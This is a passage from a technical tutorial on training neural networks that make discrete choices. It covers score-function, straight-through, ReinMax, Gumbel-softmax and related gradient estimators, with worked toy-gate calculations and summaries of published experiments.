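Most networks that sample choices also have ordinary differentiable layers. Williams showed how to train a network whose only random units are its outputs. The program computes the score at the outputs and backpropagates it through the earlier layers. A router with many layers can learn this way from a score-function estimate at its final choice.

Schulman and colleagues extend the method to stochastic computation graphs, which can combine sampled and ordinary steps in any arrangement. Some nodes in these graphs are samples from distributions that depend on the nodes feeding into them. Some of the others are costs, and the loss is their sum.

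To estimate a parameter's gradient, the program follows every differentiable path from the parameter until it reaches a loss term or a sampled node. At a loss term, it adds the ordinary derivative along the path. At a sampled node, it adds the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled value, multiplied by the sum of all loss terms that the node influences.

The following graph has a sampled node in the middle:

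```
p     = sigmoid(a)
h     = 1 with probability p, otherwise 0
cost1 = (v*h - 0.45)**2
cost2 = 0.05*p
```

This example uses the toy gate with a weight v after the choice and a small penalty on the probability of opening. Let p = 0.2 and v = 1. The parameter a affects cost1 through the sampled node h and affects cost2 directly. The weight v affects only cost1.

If the gate opens, the estimate for a is 0.8 × 0.3025 from the score term plus 0.05 × 0.16 from the penalty, which totals 0.250. The estimate for v is the ordinary derivative, 2 × (1 − 0.45) = 1.1. If the gate stays shut, the estimate for a is −0.0405 + 0.008 = −0.0325 and the estimate for v is 0. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the estimates average 0.024 for a and 0.22 for v, which are the exact gradients.

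A programmer doesn't have to write these rules by hand. Schulman and colleagues define a surrogate loss, an expression whose ordinary derivative is the whole estimator. For this graph it is

surrogate = log-probability of the sampled h × [cost1] + cost1 + cost2,

where the brackets mean that the backward pass treats the value as a constant. PyTorch provides this operation as `detach` and TensorFlow as `stop_gradient`. To use a baseline, the programmer replaces [cost1] with [cost1 − b].

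Without the brackets, the backward pass would also differentiate cost1 inside the product, an error that is easy to miss. When the gate opens, this adds log(0.2) × 1.1 = −1.77 to the gradient for v, changing it from 1.1 to −0.67. The surrogate's value is also a poor guide to progress, and only its gradient is meaningful. In the same run, the value is about −0.17, although the two costs add up to 0.3125.

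The surrogate works for first derivatives, but differentiating its gradient again can give a wrong second derivative. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the true second derivative is −4 and the surrogate method returns −2. The error occurs because the surrogate treats the bracketed cost as a constant, ignoring its dependence on the parameter. This matters for methods that need second derivatives, including those that train a model by differentiating through another model's learning step.

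DiCE multiplies each cost by exp(τ − [τ]), where τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the sampled choices that influence the cost, and [τ] is the same sum treated as a constant during differentiation. This factor equals 1, so it leaves the value of the loss unchanged, but its derivative is the score. Differentiating the loss repeatedly then gives correct estimators of derivatives of every order. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues compared estimates from 100,000 samples with the exact derivatives and found correlations of 0.999 for the first derivatives and 0.97 for the second.

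### Crediting choices for later costs

In the small graph, the score of h multiplies cost1 but not cost2, because h has no influence on cost2. Including cost2 would add noise to the estimate but would not bias it. The value of cost2 is fixed before the program samples h, so, like a baseline, it averages to zero when multiplied by the score.

The same argument applies to a sequence of choices. Rewards that arrive before an action can't depend on it, so the program scores each action only by the rewards that follow. In reinforcement learning, the estimator for the gradient of the expected total reward is

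Σ (gradient of the log-probability of action t) × (sum of rewards from step t onwards − b),

summed over all steps t. The baseline b can depend on the situation at step t, and a common choice is a prediction of the remaining reward from there.

How much this helps depends on the graph. If the program with 101 gates had a separate loss for each gate, it would score each gate only by its own loss, and the estimate with the best baseline would again be exactly 0.016 in every run. If the gates acted in sequence and each one influenced everything after it, the program would score the last gate by one loss and the first by all 101. If a later layer combined all the gates' outputs into a single loss, every gate would influence that loss and the rule would remove nothing.

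A game with a single reward at the end has the same difficulty, since every move comes before the result. Williams says his method for this case spreads credit or blame evenly over all earlier steps, and reports that it was especially slow in simulations. The method makes a good move in a lost game less likely, and only averaging over many games corrects this.

A program can reduce this noise by learning to predict the later costs. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* calls such a prediction a critic when it takes the sampled choice into account. The program multiplies the score by the critic's prediction instead of the measured cost, which averages out the randomness of later choices. The program can also update the parameters before the rest of the graph has run. An exact critic adds no bias, but errors in a learned critic can bias the gradient.

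*Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) suggests that the plain REINFORCE gradient may see little use because of its high variance. It says that people often prefer biased methods such as temporal-difference learning, which trains predictions of future reward partly on the model's own later predictions.

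## Straight-through estimators, which treat the choice as the identity

A score-function estimator uses one number from each run, the loss. If every operation after the choice is differentiable, a backward pass can also compute the slope of the loss with respect to the choice's output. Ordinary backpropagation then multiplies this slope by zero, because the choice is flat. A straight-through estimator makes the same hard choice in the forward pass, but multiplies the slope by 1 in the backward pass, as if the choice were the identity function, whose output equals its input.

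### Origin and implementation

*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the perceptron algorithm of the 1950s, which trained a single threshold unit by replacing the threshold's slope with that of the identity. Geoffrey Hinton extended it to networks with several layers in a 2012 online course, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues). The course describes a network that compresses 2,000 word counts from a document into 30 binary numbers and then reconstructs the counts. Hinton and colleagues first added noise during training to force the 30 units towards 0 or 1, but Alex Krizhevsky later found it easier to sample each unit as 0 or 1. According to the lecture's transcript, *Semantic Hashing*, the backward pass then treats each unit as if it had passed on its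 probability instead of the sampled value. Another lecture, *Using noise as a regularizer*, applies the same rule to ordinary hidden units, which are sampled to reduce overfitting.

For the toy gate, the rule takes one extra line of code:

```
p = sigmoid(a)
h = 1 with probability p, otherwise 0
h = p - [p] + h
```

As in the surrogate loss of the previous section, the brackets mark a value that the backward pass treats as a constant. In the forward pass, the two copies of p cancel, so h is exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass, only the first p has a slope, so the slope of the loss with respect to h passes to p unchanged. Multiplying it by the sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p), gives the slope of the loss with respect to a.

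Writing a − [a] + h in the last line leaves out the sigmoid's slope. Bengio and colleagues, who named the estimator, define it this way and treat the version with the slope as a variant. The variant fits the transcript's description better, and most later analysis and the calculations below use it. The two gradient estimates differ only by the positive factor p(1 − p), so for a single gate they always have the same sign.

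When there are more than two options, a softmax function turns their scores into probabilities. The sampled choice becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the backward pass treats that list as if it were the probabilities.

### The 2013 gating experiment

Bengio and colleagues also tried straight-through on the digit-recognition network from the previous section. Each of its 2,000 gates multiplies the output of one hidden unit. A separate, narrower network computes the gates, and a penalty keeps most of them shut. They compared several kinds of gate:

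| Gate | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled, straight-through | 1.42% | 1.39% |
| Rectifier, without sampling | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Rectifier with added noise | 1.52% | 1.87% |
| Sampled, score-function | 1.78% | 1.89% |

The straight-through estimator had the lowest error on both sets of images, which surprised the researchers. It worked best when the gradient was not multiplied by the sigmoid's slope. Unlike the score-function gates, its gates used the same learning rate as the rest of the network.

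The margin over the rectifier is only 0.21 percentage points, or 21 of the 10,000 images in the standard test set, and the comparison gives one figure per method with no spread over repeated runs. The rectifier network also fitted the training data much more closely, so some of straight-through's advantage may come from its noise preventing overfitting rather than from better gradients. Still, the experiment showed that a biased estimator with no guarantees could train thousands of gates at once.

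Training gates on hidden units with a straight-through estimator does not save compute during training. Each hidden unit's output H is multiplied by its gate h, so the gradient of the loss with respect to h is the gradient with respect to the product, times H. H must therefore be computed even when the gate is shut and the forward pass could have skipped the unit. The saving comes only after training, when gradients are no longer needed. Routers in mixture-of-experts layers have the same problem, and methods such as DenseMixer run every expert during training to obtain a straight-through gradient.

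### One slope for each choice

Straight-through needs one forward pass and one backward pass, however many choices the network makes. It needs no baseline and no extra samples.

The straight-through estimator's main statistical advantage appears when there are many choices. For the single gate in the toy example, at p = 0.2, it is slightly noisier than the score-function estimator without a baseline. The slope of the loss, 2(h − 0.45), is 1.1 if the gate opens and −0.9 if it stays shut. Multiplying by p(1 − p) = 0.16 gives estimates of 0.176 and −0.144, with a standard deviation of 0.128, compared with 0.113 for the score-function estimator.

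With 101 such gates and only the total loss available, the score-function estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 even with the best constant baseline. The straight-through estimate has a standard deviation of 0.128 for any number of gates, because the losses add up and the other gates don't affect each gate's slope. With 10,000 gates, the score-function estimate would have a standard deviation of 1.6 with the best constant baseline.

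### The wrong direction on the toy gate

The average of the two straight-through estimates is

0.2 × 0.176 + 0.8 × (−0.144) = −0.08.

The exact gradient is 0.016, so the straight-through estimator opens the gate when it should close it. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise in the estimate but leaves it with the wrong sign.

The three-number chain in the first section, which passed the fraction p straight into the loss, also has a gradient of −0.08. The two gradients match because the slope of a quadratic loss changes linearly with the output, so the average of the slopes at 0 and 1 is the slope at the average output, p. On this loss, straight-through therefore minimises the loss of the average output instead of the average loss.

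For any p, the average estimate is p(1 − p) × 2(p − 0.45). It is negative below 0.45 and positive above, so training settles at p = 0.45 wherever it starts. The expected loss there is 0.2475, compared with 0.2025 for a gate that never opens.

Bengio and colleagues claim that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer of units, though not necessarily for deeper networks. The toy gate is a single-layer counterexample. The claim holds if the loss only rises or only falls between h = 0 and h = 1, because the slope at each end then has the same sign as the difference between the ends. In the toy example, the loss falls until h = 0.45 and then rises. The slope at a shut gate is −0.9, so a small increase in h would lower the loss, but the gate can only jump to 1, where the loss is higher than at 0.

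The error also depends on how the programmer writes the loss. If h is 0 or 1, then h² = h, so

(h − 0.45)² = h² − 0.9h + 0.2025 = 0.1h + 0.2025.

The two sides of this equation give the same loss in every run that can occur. Straight-through gives the exact gradient on the right-hand side, 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016, with no variance, but it averages −0.08 on the left-hand side. The difference comes entirely from values of h between 0 and 1, which the gate never produces. In a real network, nobody can rewrite the loss this way without first knowing how much each choice changes it, which is what the estimator is meant to measure.

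### A first-order approximation

Since subtracting the average loss from every option's loss leaves the exact gradient unchanged, the gradient also equals

Σ p(z) × (L(y) − L(z)) × gradient of p(y), summed over all pairs of options y and z.

Here z is the option that a run samples, and y is an alternative that it might have sampled. The run gives L(z) but not L(y). It does give the slope of the loss at z, and straight-through uses that slope to guess the missing difference:

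L(y) − L(z) ≈ (slope at z) × (y − z).

*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proves that the average straight-through estimate equals the sum above with this guess replacing each true difference. Earlier work had proved this only for two options. The guess is a first-order approximation, called the forward Euler method in numerical analysis, and it is exact if the loss is linear in the choice.

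For the toy gate, the true difference between open and shut is 0.1. Estimating this difference from the slope gives −0.9 when the gate is shut and 1.1 when it is open. The gate is shut in 80% of runs, so the average estimate is −0.5, and multiplying by 0.16 gives −0.08 again.

*Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) derives the straight-through estimator for networks with several layers of sampled binary units. The derivation replaces the loss and each later layer's probabilities with linear approximations around the sampled values. With a single sampled layer, only the loss has to be approximated. Each additional layer adds its own error, which is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' warning about deeper networks.

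*GradInf* (Arya, Huot and colleagues, 2026) locates the error in a similar place. It splits gradient estimators into two parts. The first pairs a random program with a slightly perturbed copy of itself, and the second estimates how much the two outputs differ. In this classification, straight-through shares its first part with an estimator called BitFlip1 but uses an approximation called moment closure for the second.

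### ReinMax

Liu and colleagues use the first-order reading to build a better estimator, ReinMax. It averages the slopes at both options:

L(y) − L(z) ≈ ½ × (slope at z + slope at y) × (y − z).

Averaging the slopes at 0 and 1 is Heun's method, or the trapezoidal rule. For the toy gate it gives ½ × (1.1 − 0.9) = 0.1, which is the true difference. As *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) points out, the formula is exact for every quadratic loss. For a gate with loss αh² + βh + γ, the slopes are β at 0 and 2α + β at 1. Their average is α + β, which equals the loss at 1 minus the loss at 0.

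A single run gives the slope at only one option, so ReinMax has to combine the two slopes over many runs. For a gate, the target is p(1 − p) times the average of the slopes at 0 and 1. The open slope turns up in a fraction p of runs and the shut slope in a fraction 1 − p. Dividing each run's straight-through estimate by twice the probability of its outcome makes the two slopes count equally:

- if the gate opens, the estimate is ½(1 − p) × (slope at 1)
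- if it stays shut, the estimate is ½p × (slope at 0).

At p = 0.2 these are 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44 and 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09. Their probability-weighted average is 0.2 × 0.44 − 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.016, which is the exact gradient.

| Estimator | If open | If shut | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function, no baseline | 0.242 | −0.0405 | 0.016 | 0.113 |
| Straight-through | 0.176 | −0.144 | −0.080 | 0.128 |
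| ReinMax | 0.440 | −0.090 | 0.016 | 0.212 |

For any number of options, ReinMax computes the straight-through estimate twice, first with the probabilities in the softmax's slope replaced by the midpoint between them and the sampled choice, and then in the ordinary way. It doubles the first estimate and subtracts half of the second. With an open gate, the midpoint of 0.2 and 1 is 0.6, and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.1 − ½ × 0.16 × 1.1 = 0.44, as before. Both estimates use the same slope of the loss, so the network runs only once forward and once backward. The *ReinMax* software package does all this in one function call.

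The smaller bias comes with more variance, which Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, attribute to the midpoint's dependence on the sampled option.

ReinMax is exact only if the loss is quadratic. With a loss of |h − 0.45|³, the true difference in loss between an open and a shut gate is 0.075, and ReinMax's average estimate is 0.15. This is twice the true value, but it has the right sign, so it still closes the gate. Straight-through's average estimate at p = 0.2 is −0.30, which opens it. Liu and colleagues ran similar tests with 128 gates and powers of 1.5, 2 and 3. For all three powers, ReinMax came close to the best possible loss and straight-through did poorly.

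The gap was much smaller on ListOps, a benchmark where a network must learn to parse nested list operations. Straight-through reached 66.3% test accuracy and ReinMax 68.1%, with ReinMax's results spread by about one percentage point across runs. The toy loss is unusually hard for straight-through because its minimum lies almost halfway between the two options. The first-order guess may be good enough when the loss changes more steadily from one option to the other.

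The derivation also helps in choosing the temperature, a number that programmers often divide the scores by before the softmax in the backward pass, hoping to reduce the bias. Liu and colleagues found that straight-through and ReinMax worked best at temperatures of 1 or more, while straight-through versions of the Gumbel-softmax relaxation worked best at 1 or less. The derivations of straight-through and ReinMax don't involve a temperature, so lowering it doesn't bring straight-through closer to the exact gradient. Raising it makes the estimates steadier but somewhat less accurate.

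### Rounding weights

In quantised networks, the discrete step is usually deterministic rounding. A program that trains with rounded weights typically also keeps a higher-precision copy of each weight. The forward pass uses the rounded value, and the backward pass treats rounding as the identity. The optimiser updates the higher-precision copy, so small updates can accumulate until the rounded value changes.

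Suppose the permitted values are multiples of 0.25, the precise weight is 0.34, and the loss is (q − 0.3)², where q is the rounded weight. Then q is 0.25 and the slope is −0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the precise weight rises by 0.01 per step, and after four steps it reaches 0.38, which rounds to 0.5. The slope is now 0.4, so the next step takes the weight back to 0.34, and the cycle repeats.

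The rounded weight is 0.25 in 80% of steps and 0.5 in the other 20%, which averages to the target of 0.3. The average loss is 0.01, four times the 0.0025 that the network would have if the weight stayed at 0.25. Straight-through makes the same error here as it did with the toy gate, though this time nothing is chosen at random. It brings the average output to the target, which no permitted value can reach. Lowering the learning rate makes the precise weight swing less, but that weight still hovers around 0.375, where the rounded value switches.

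Many researchers replace the identity with a curve that is closer to the rounding function's staircase. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (2024) casts doubt on whether this helps for weights. It bounds how far training with such a curve can drift from training with the plain straight-through estimator at a suitably rescaled learning rate. Each step of ordinary gradient descent widens the gap by at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to the difference between the two networks' gradients and the other to the square of the learning rate. If the networks start close together and the steps are small, they should stay close for some time. The bound divides by the curve's smallest slope, so it is useless if the slope can fall to zero.

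### Which surrogate works for activations

The choice of surrogate matters more when the network rounds its activations (the outputs of its units) than when it rounds its weights. A weight's surrogate slope only rescales that weight's own update. But an activation's surrogate slope affects the gradient of every weight that feeds into the unit, and it varies between inputs, so it can change the direction of the total gradient.

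Yin and colleagues analyse a network with two layers of weights. The units between them output 1 if their input is positive and 0 otherwise. A second network of the same form, with fixed weights, supplies the correct answers, and the inputs are Gaussian. For a single input the gradient of the first layer's weights is zero, as for any threshold. The loss averaged over all inputs is smooth, and its true gradient is known in closed form, so they can compare it with the average straight-through direction. They test the slopes of three functions as surrogates for the threshold's slope:

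- the identity, with slope 1 everywhere
- the ReLU, with slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise
- a clipped ReLU, with slope 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 elsewhere.

On average, none of the three directions points against the true gradient. Yin and colleagues also prove that, for the ReLU and the clipped ReLU, a small enough learning rate makes the loss fall at every step and training converge to a minimum or a saddle point. A saddle point is flat like a minimum, but the loss falls away from it in some directions. The proof assumes unlimited data and first-layer weights that stay away from zero.

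As training approaches some local minima, the direction the identity gives for the first-layer weights becomes almost perpendicular to the true gradient but does not shrink to zero. Steps in that direction no longer reliably lower the loss, and Yin and colleagues conclude that the loss begins to rise and training becomes unstable. The average directions from the ReLU and the clipped ReLU do fall to zero at these minima, so training can settle there.

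The minima in this proof are inferior ones, which training might do well to leave. Their formula gives an identity direction of zero at the best solution, where the weights match those of the second network. The evidence that a poor surrogate can ruin a good solution comes instead from experiments on image classification, with activations rounded to 4 levels (2 bits) or 16 levels (4 bits). The table gives validation accuracy:

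| Network and activations | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 2-bit, MNIST digits | 98.49% | 99.24% | 99.23% |
| VGG-11, 2-bit, CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
| ResNet-20, 2-bit, CIFAR-10 | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-20, 4-bit, CIFAR-10 | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

The choice of surrogate made little difference in the shallow LeNet-5 but a very large one in ResNet-20. Yin and colleagues then took the two good 4-bit ResNet-20 solutions and continued training them with the identity as the surrogate, at a learning rate of only 0.00001. The loss and the error rose markedly within 20 epochs (passes through the data). After 200 more epochs at normal learning rates, the network had settled on a much worse solution.

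The clipped ReLU probably does best because it is flat in the same two regions as the rounded activation, which outputs 0 for all negative inputs and its highest level for all large ones. The identity passes a gradient in both regions, even though fairly large changes in the input there have no effect on the output.

### Codebooks and chunk boundaries

Liu and colleagues remark that, without a theory, researchers had to develop variants of straight-through for each application by trial and error. One of their examples is learning a codebook, a table of learned entries that image and audio tokenisers use to turn continuous data into discrete tokens. An encoder network outputs a list of numbers, and the program replaces it with the nearest entry in the codebook. The backward pass copies the gradient at the chosen entry to the encoder's output, as if the replacement had not happened.

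If the encoder outputs 0.8 and the nearest table entry is 1, the encoder receives the slope of the loss at 1, which may differ from the slope at 0.8. Training usually adds a penalty on the distance between the encoder's output and the entry, which keeps this error small. The copied gradient also bypasses the table, so the entries need a separate training rule, and an entry that no input selects may never improve.

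H-Net, a language model published in 2025, uses a straight-through estimator to learn how to divide text into chunks. It reads raw bytes, whereas most language models rely on a fixed tokeniser. A small boundary network gives each byte a probability of starting a new chunk, and H-Net makes a cut wherever that probability is at least one half. The main network then processes one vector per chunk. When H-Net spreads the results back over the bytes, it multiplies them by c + [1 − c], where c is the probability of the chosen option, cut or no cut. This factor is always 1 in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the bracketed term is treated as a constant, so the factor's slope in c is 1 and the boundary network receives a gradient.

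That gradient measures whether a stronger or weaker contribution from the chunk would lower the loss, but not the effect of moving the boundary, because measuring that would require running the main network on different chunks. H-Net also blends neighbouring chunks in proportion to the boundary probabilities, and this smooth step gives the boundary network a second gradient that needs no straight-through rule.

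*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) adapts three simulations of many interacting agents so that automatic differentiation can be applied to them. In one, each worker joins whichever firm offers the most. The paper compares the resulting gradients with the measured effects of small parameter changes. The gradients can fail, particularly when a simulation departs far from its mean-field approximation, which replaces the individual agents with their average behaviour.

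## Replacing the choice with a smooth approximation

The forward and backward passes of a straight-through estimator don't match, and as *The Concrete Distribution* points out, nobody has shown that the result is the gradient of any loss function. A relaxation removes the mismatch by using the same smooth function in both passes. The network computes with a blend of the options, and ordinary backpropagation gives the correct gradient for that blended network. After training, the network usually switches back to hard choices.

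### The Gumbel-max trick

The usual relaxation starts from an unusual way of sampling. For each option i, the program draws a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), which has a Gumbel distribution. It then picks the option with the largest value of

log pᵢ + gᵢ.

This picks option i with probability exactly pᵢ. Let wᵢ = −log uᵢ, which is an exponentially distributed waiting time with rate 1. Dividing it by pᵢ gives a waiting time with rate pᵢ, and the option with the largest sum is the one with the smallest wᵢ/pᵢ. The chance that option i has the shortest wait is its share of the total rate, which is pᵢ because the probabilities sum to 1.

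Suppose three options have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the draws are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.45. The sums are −0.88, 0.30 and −1.38, so the program picks option 2.

All the randomness now comes from noise that doesn't depend on the parameters. With the noise fixed, the parameters affect the sums smoothly, and only the final argmax is flat.

### Gumbel-softmax

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace the argmax with a softmax:

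yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/T).

T is the temperature. With the draws above, the blend is 21%, 67% and 12% at T = 1, and 8%, 88% and 3% at T = 0.5. At T = 0.1, option 2 has more than 99.99%. At every temperature, option i has the largest share with probability pᵢ, so picking the option with the largest share always gives a correct sample. *The Concrete Distribution* independently introduced the same construction. "Concrete" is a contraction of "continuous" and "discrete".

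The method's advantage is that the relaxed loss is differentiable. With the noise fixed, a small change in a parameter produces a small change in the loss, so, unlike with the hard sampler, the derivative of the average loss equals the average of the derivatives. One backward pass therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the relaxed expected loss, without a baseline or surrogate.

However, the smooth approximation's gradient is the gradient of a different objective. The network trains on fractional choices that it will never make in use, so the loss must be defined for those choices too.

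### The toy gate at four temperatures

With two options, the difference between the two Gumbel draws simplifies to log u − log(1 − u), so the relaxed toy gate is

```
noise = log(u) - log(1 - u)
x     = sigmoid((a + noise) / T)
loss  = (x - 0.45)**2
```

Each run's gradient estimate is 2(x − 0.45) × x(1 − x)/T. Averaging it over the distribution of x at p = 0.2 gives the following results, where the exact gradient of the hard gate is 0.016:

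| Temperature | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.023 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | −0.019 | 0.097 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.75 |

At temperature 1 the estimate has the wrong sign, as the straight-through estimate did, because a soft gate can take values near 0.45. Training at this temperature settles at about p = 0.38, where the hard gate's expected loss is 0.240, compared with 0.2025 for a gate that never opens. The sign is correct only below a temperature of about 0.175.

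Lowering the temperature reduces the bias, because x moves closer to 0 or 1 and the relaxed loss approaches the hard one, but it also raises the variance. At T = 0.01, only about 1.5% of runs give an x between 0.01 and 0.99. These runs are close to the point where the gate switches, and their gradient estimates range from −8 to 11, while the other runs have a slope of nearly zero. The runs near the switching point supply the derivative that automatic differentiation misses at a jump. That derivative is the density of runs at the switching point (0.16) times the jump in the loss (0.1), or 0.016.

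At low temperatures the variance is roughly 0.0056/T, so halving the temperature doubles the variance. At T = 0.1 the relaxed estimate is still biased, and it is already noisier than the score-function estimate without a baseline, which has a standard deviation of 0.113. As with straight-through, though, other gates add no noise. With 101 gates whose losses are summed, the standard deviation at T = 1 is still 0.058.

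### Choosing a temperature

*The Concrete Distribution* warns that networks can learn to use the fractions. A hard choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, but a fraction can carry much more, and performance drops when the program rounds it. The paper therefore suggests a temperature of at most 1/(n − 1), which keeps the distribution of blends from peaking in the interior, away from the hard choices. It calls this guideline conservative, and in its experiments the best temperatures were 1 for four options and 2/3 for eight, well above the limits of 1/3 and 1/7.

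For a gate, the limit on T is 1, and the toy gate still has a gradient with the wrong sign at T = 1. The guideline prevents the noise from concentrating at a fractional value, but the loss can still be lower at a fractional value than at 0 or 1.

Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it during training, stopping at 0.5 in one set of experiments. On another task, they found a fixed temperature of 1 sufficient. *The Concrete Distribution* also used fixed temperatures and did not find lowering them important. Many networks seem to tolerate more bias than the toy gate does.

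### The cost of a blend

A blend of experts needs the output of every expert, even one whose share is 1%. If 32 layers each choose one of eight experts, a soft version runs 256 experts where the hard version runs 32. This gives up the saving that conditional computation was for. (Routers for mixtures of experts have their own soft versions, which a later section covers.)

Blending takes little computation when the options are only inputs to a shared network. Jang and colleagues trained an image model with an unknown class label. The exact method runs the rest of the model once for each possible label, while the relaxation runs it once on a blend of labels. *The Concrete Distribution* says that the exact sum over options is always the better choice when it is computationally feasible.

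### Hard forward, soft backward

A blend doesn't work in some networks, such as one that builds a parse tree by choosing which two words to join next. Jang and colleagues propose straight-through Gumbel-softmax for such networks. The forward pass uses the hard choice from the Gumbel-max trick, and the backward pass uses the gradient of the soft blend computed from the same noise. The forward pass can then skip the unchosen options.

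This makes the toy gate's bias worse. At T = 1 the average estimate is −0.050, about twice as far below zero as the fully soft version's average, with a standard deviation of 0.146. At T = 0.1 the average is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.52.

*Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (Paulus, Maddison and Krause, 2020) removes part of this noise. Many draws of the Gumbel noise lead to the same hard choice, but each gives a different soft slope. The paper's Gumbel-Rao estimator makes the hard choice, runs the network once, then redraws the noise K times from the values that lead to that choice and averages the K soft slopes. The estimate's mean stays the same and its variance falls, so the total error can only shrink.

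With unlimited redraws, the standard deviation of the toy gate's estimate at T = 0.1 falls from 0.52 to 0.20. As the temperature approaches zero, the estimate approaches 0.44 for an open gate and −0.09 for a shut one. These are ReinMax's two estimates from the previous section, so the two methods give the same estimates for a gate in this limit.

Paulus and colleagues tested the estimator on ListOps with expressions of up to 10 symbols. At a temperature of 0.01, straight-through Gumbel-softmax reached 38.8% accuracy and Gumbel-Rao with 10 redraws reached 66.4%. At a temperature of 1, the figures were 65.8% and 66.7%. The averaging therefore improves accuracy greatly at low temperatures but adds little when the temperature is already well chosen.

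They consider the compute needed for redrawing usually negligible compared with what the network uses. In Wang and Bui's comparison on small image models, Gumbel-Rao was about three times slower than the other estimators.

The number of options also affects whether to keep the forward pass hard. Paulus and colleagues trained image models with discrete hidden variables and measured a bound on the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. With two options per variable and large batches, the soft version scored 96.4 and the best Gumbel-Rao version scored 96.8. With 16 options, the soft version scored 94.3 and Gumbel-Rao scored 92.2.

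### Several choices in a row

The softmax can weaken the gradient even at moderate temperatures. Friede and Niepert (2021) prove in *Efficient Learning of Discrete-Continuous Computation Graphs* that the gradient for an option's score is at most √2/T times the option's share of the blend, times the size of the gradient arriving from the loss. So an option with a share close to zero gets almost no gradient, even if choosing it would greatly reduce the loss. When soft choices are chained, any that puts nearly all its weight on one option also blocks the gradient to the choices before it.

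The first problem appeared in a network that learns to read handwritten digits from their sums alone. The network assigned two different digits to the same category and left another category unused. With constant settings, its accuracy never passed 70%.

They address this by making the Gumbel noise larger during training while keeping the temperature fixed. More noise shifts the blend toward neglected options more often, so those options receive a gradient. Accuracy rose in sudden steps as the network began to use previously unused categories, and reached about 100% in a run they show. Increasing the noise worked better than lowering the temperature. They also add shortcuts that bypass a choice at random and become rarer as training goes on, so that earlier choices receive a gradient while later ones are still being learned.

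### Learning when to stop

A network can also choose how many times to repeat a step. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), a halting unit gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the network stops once the scores add up to nearly 1. The output is a weighted sum of the steps' outputs. Each step's weight is its score, except for the last step, whose weight is 1 minus the sum of the earlier scores.

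Suppose the scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, and the steps output 4, 6 and 7. The total passes 1 at the third step, so the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the weighted output is 5.6. Raising the first score moves weight from the third step to the first, so the slope of the weighted output with respect to that score is 4 − 7 = −3. For the second score, it is 6 − 7 = −1. The halting unit therefore learns from the difference between each earlier step's output and the last step's output.

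This blend needs no extra computation, unlike a blend of experts. Each step starts from the previous step's result, so the network had to run all three steps anyway, and it stops after the third. *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016) describes the method as a differentiable while loop.

The loop still has a discontinuity. To discourage long runs, training adds a ponder cost, which *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) defines as the number of steps plus the last step's weight. In the example, the cost is 3.2. If the second score rises to 0.68, the cost falls smoothly to 3.02. At 0.70, the network stops after two steps and the cost drops abruptly to 2.7. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) points out this discontinuity. Backpropagation gives only the slope on either side of it.

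The weighted output can also fail in the same way as the soft gate. If the target is 5.6, the blend matches it exactly, even though no single step produces 5.6.

*PonderNet* (2021) averages the losses instead of the outputs. Each halting score is now the probability of stopping at that step if the network has not stopped before. With a squared loss and overall stopping probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.3 × 2.56 + 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 1.96 = 1.24. This is the exact expected loss over the random stopping time, up to the maximum number of steps, so backpropagation gives its exact gradient. Computing the sum takes only one run of the maximum length, because that run produces the output of every shorter one. Training must always run all of these steps, so stopping early saves computation only after training.

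*Learning to Ponder* (2025) applies learned halting to a language model. At each step, the method adds a vector to the model's internal state to steer it towards more deliberate reasoning, and a small controller determines whether to continue. A temperature parameter shifts the controller's decisions from soft to hard during training.

### Sampling by removing noise

*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* replaces the Gumbel construction with REDGE, a method based on image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step. REDGE starts with one random Gaussian number per option and gradually turns these numbers into a list close to a hard choice.

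Each step needs a denoiser, which estimates the original list from a noisy one. Image generators have to train a network for this. Here the original can only be one of the K hard choices, so Bayes' rule gives the answer directly:

softmax(scores + αx/σ²),

where x is the noisy list, α is the strength of the original in it, and σ is the noise level. Every step is differentiable, so the gradient passes back through them all to the scores. With a single step, x is pure noise and α is 0, so the formula returns the option probabilities and REDGE reduces to the straight-through estimator.

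The noise level before the last step acts as the temperature. The paper proves that the gradient of the sampling procedure vanishes as this level falls to zero with the other steps fixed, because the last step then maps almost every input to a hard choice. It recommends three or five steps and a fairly high final noise level.

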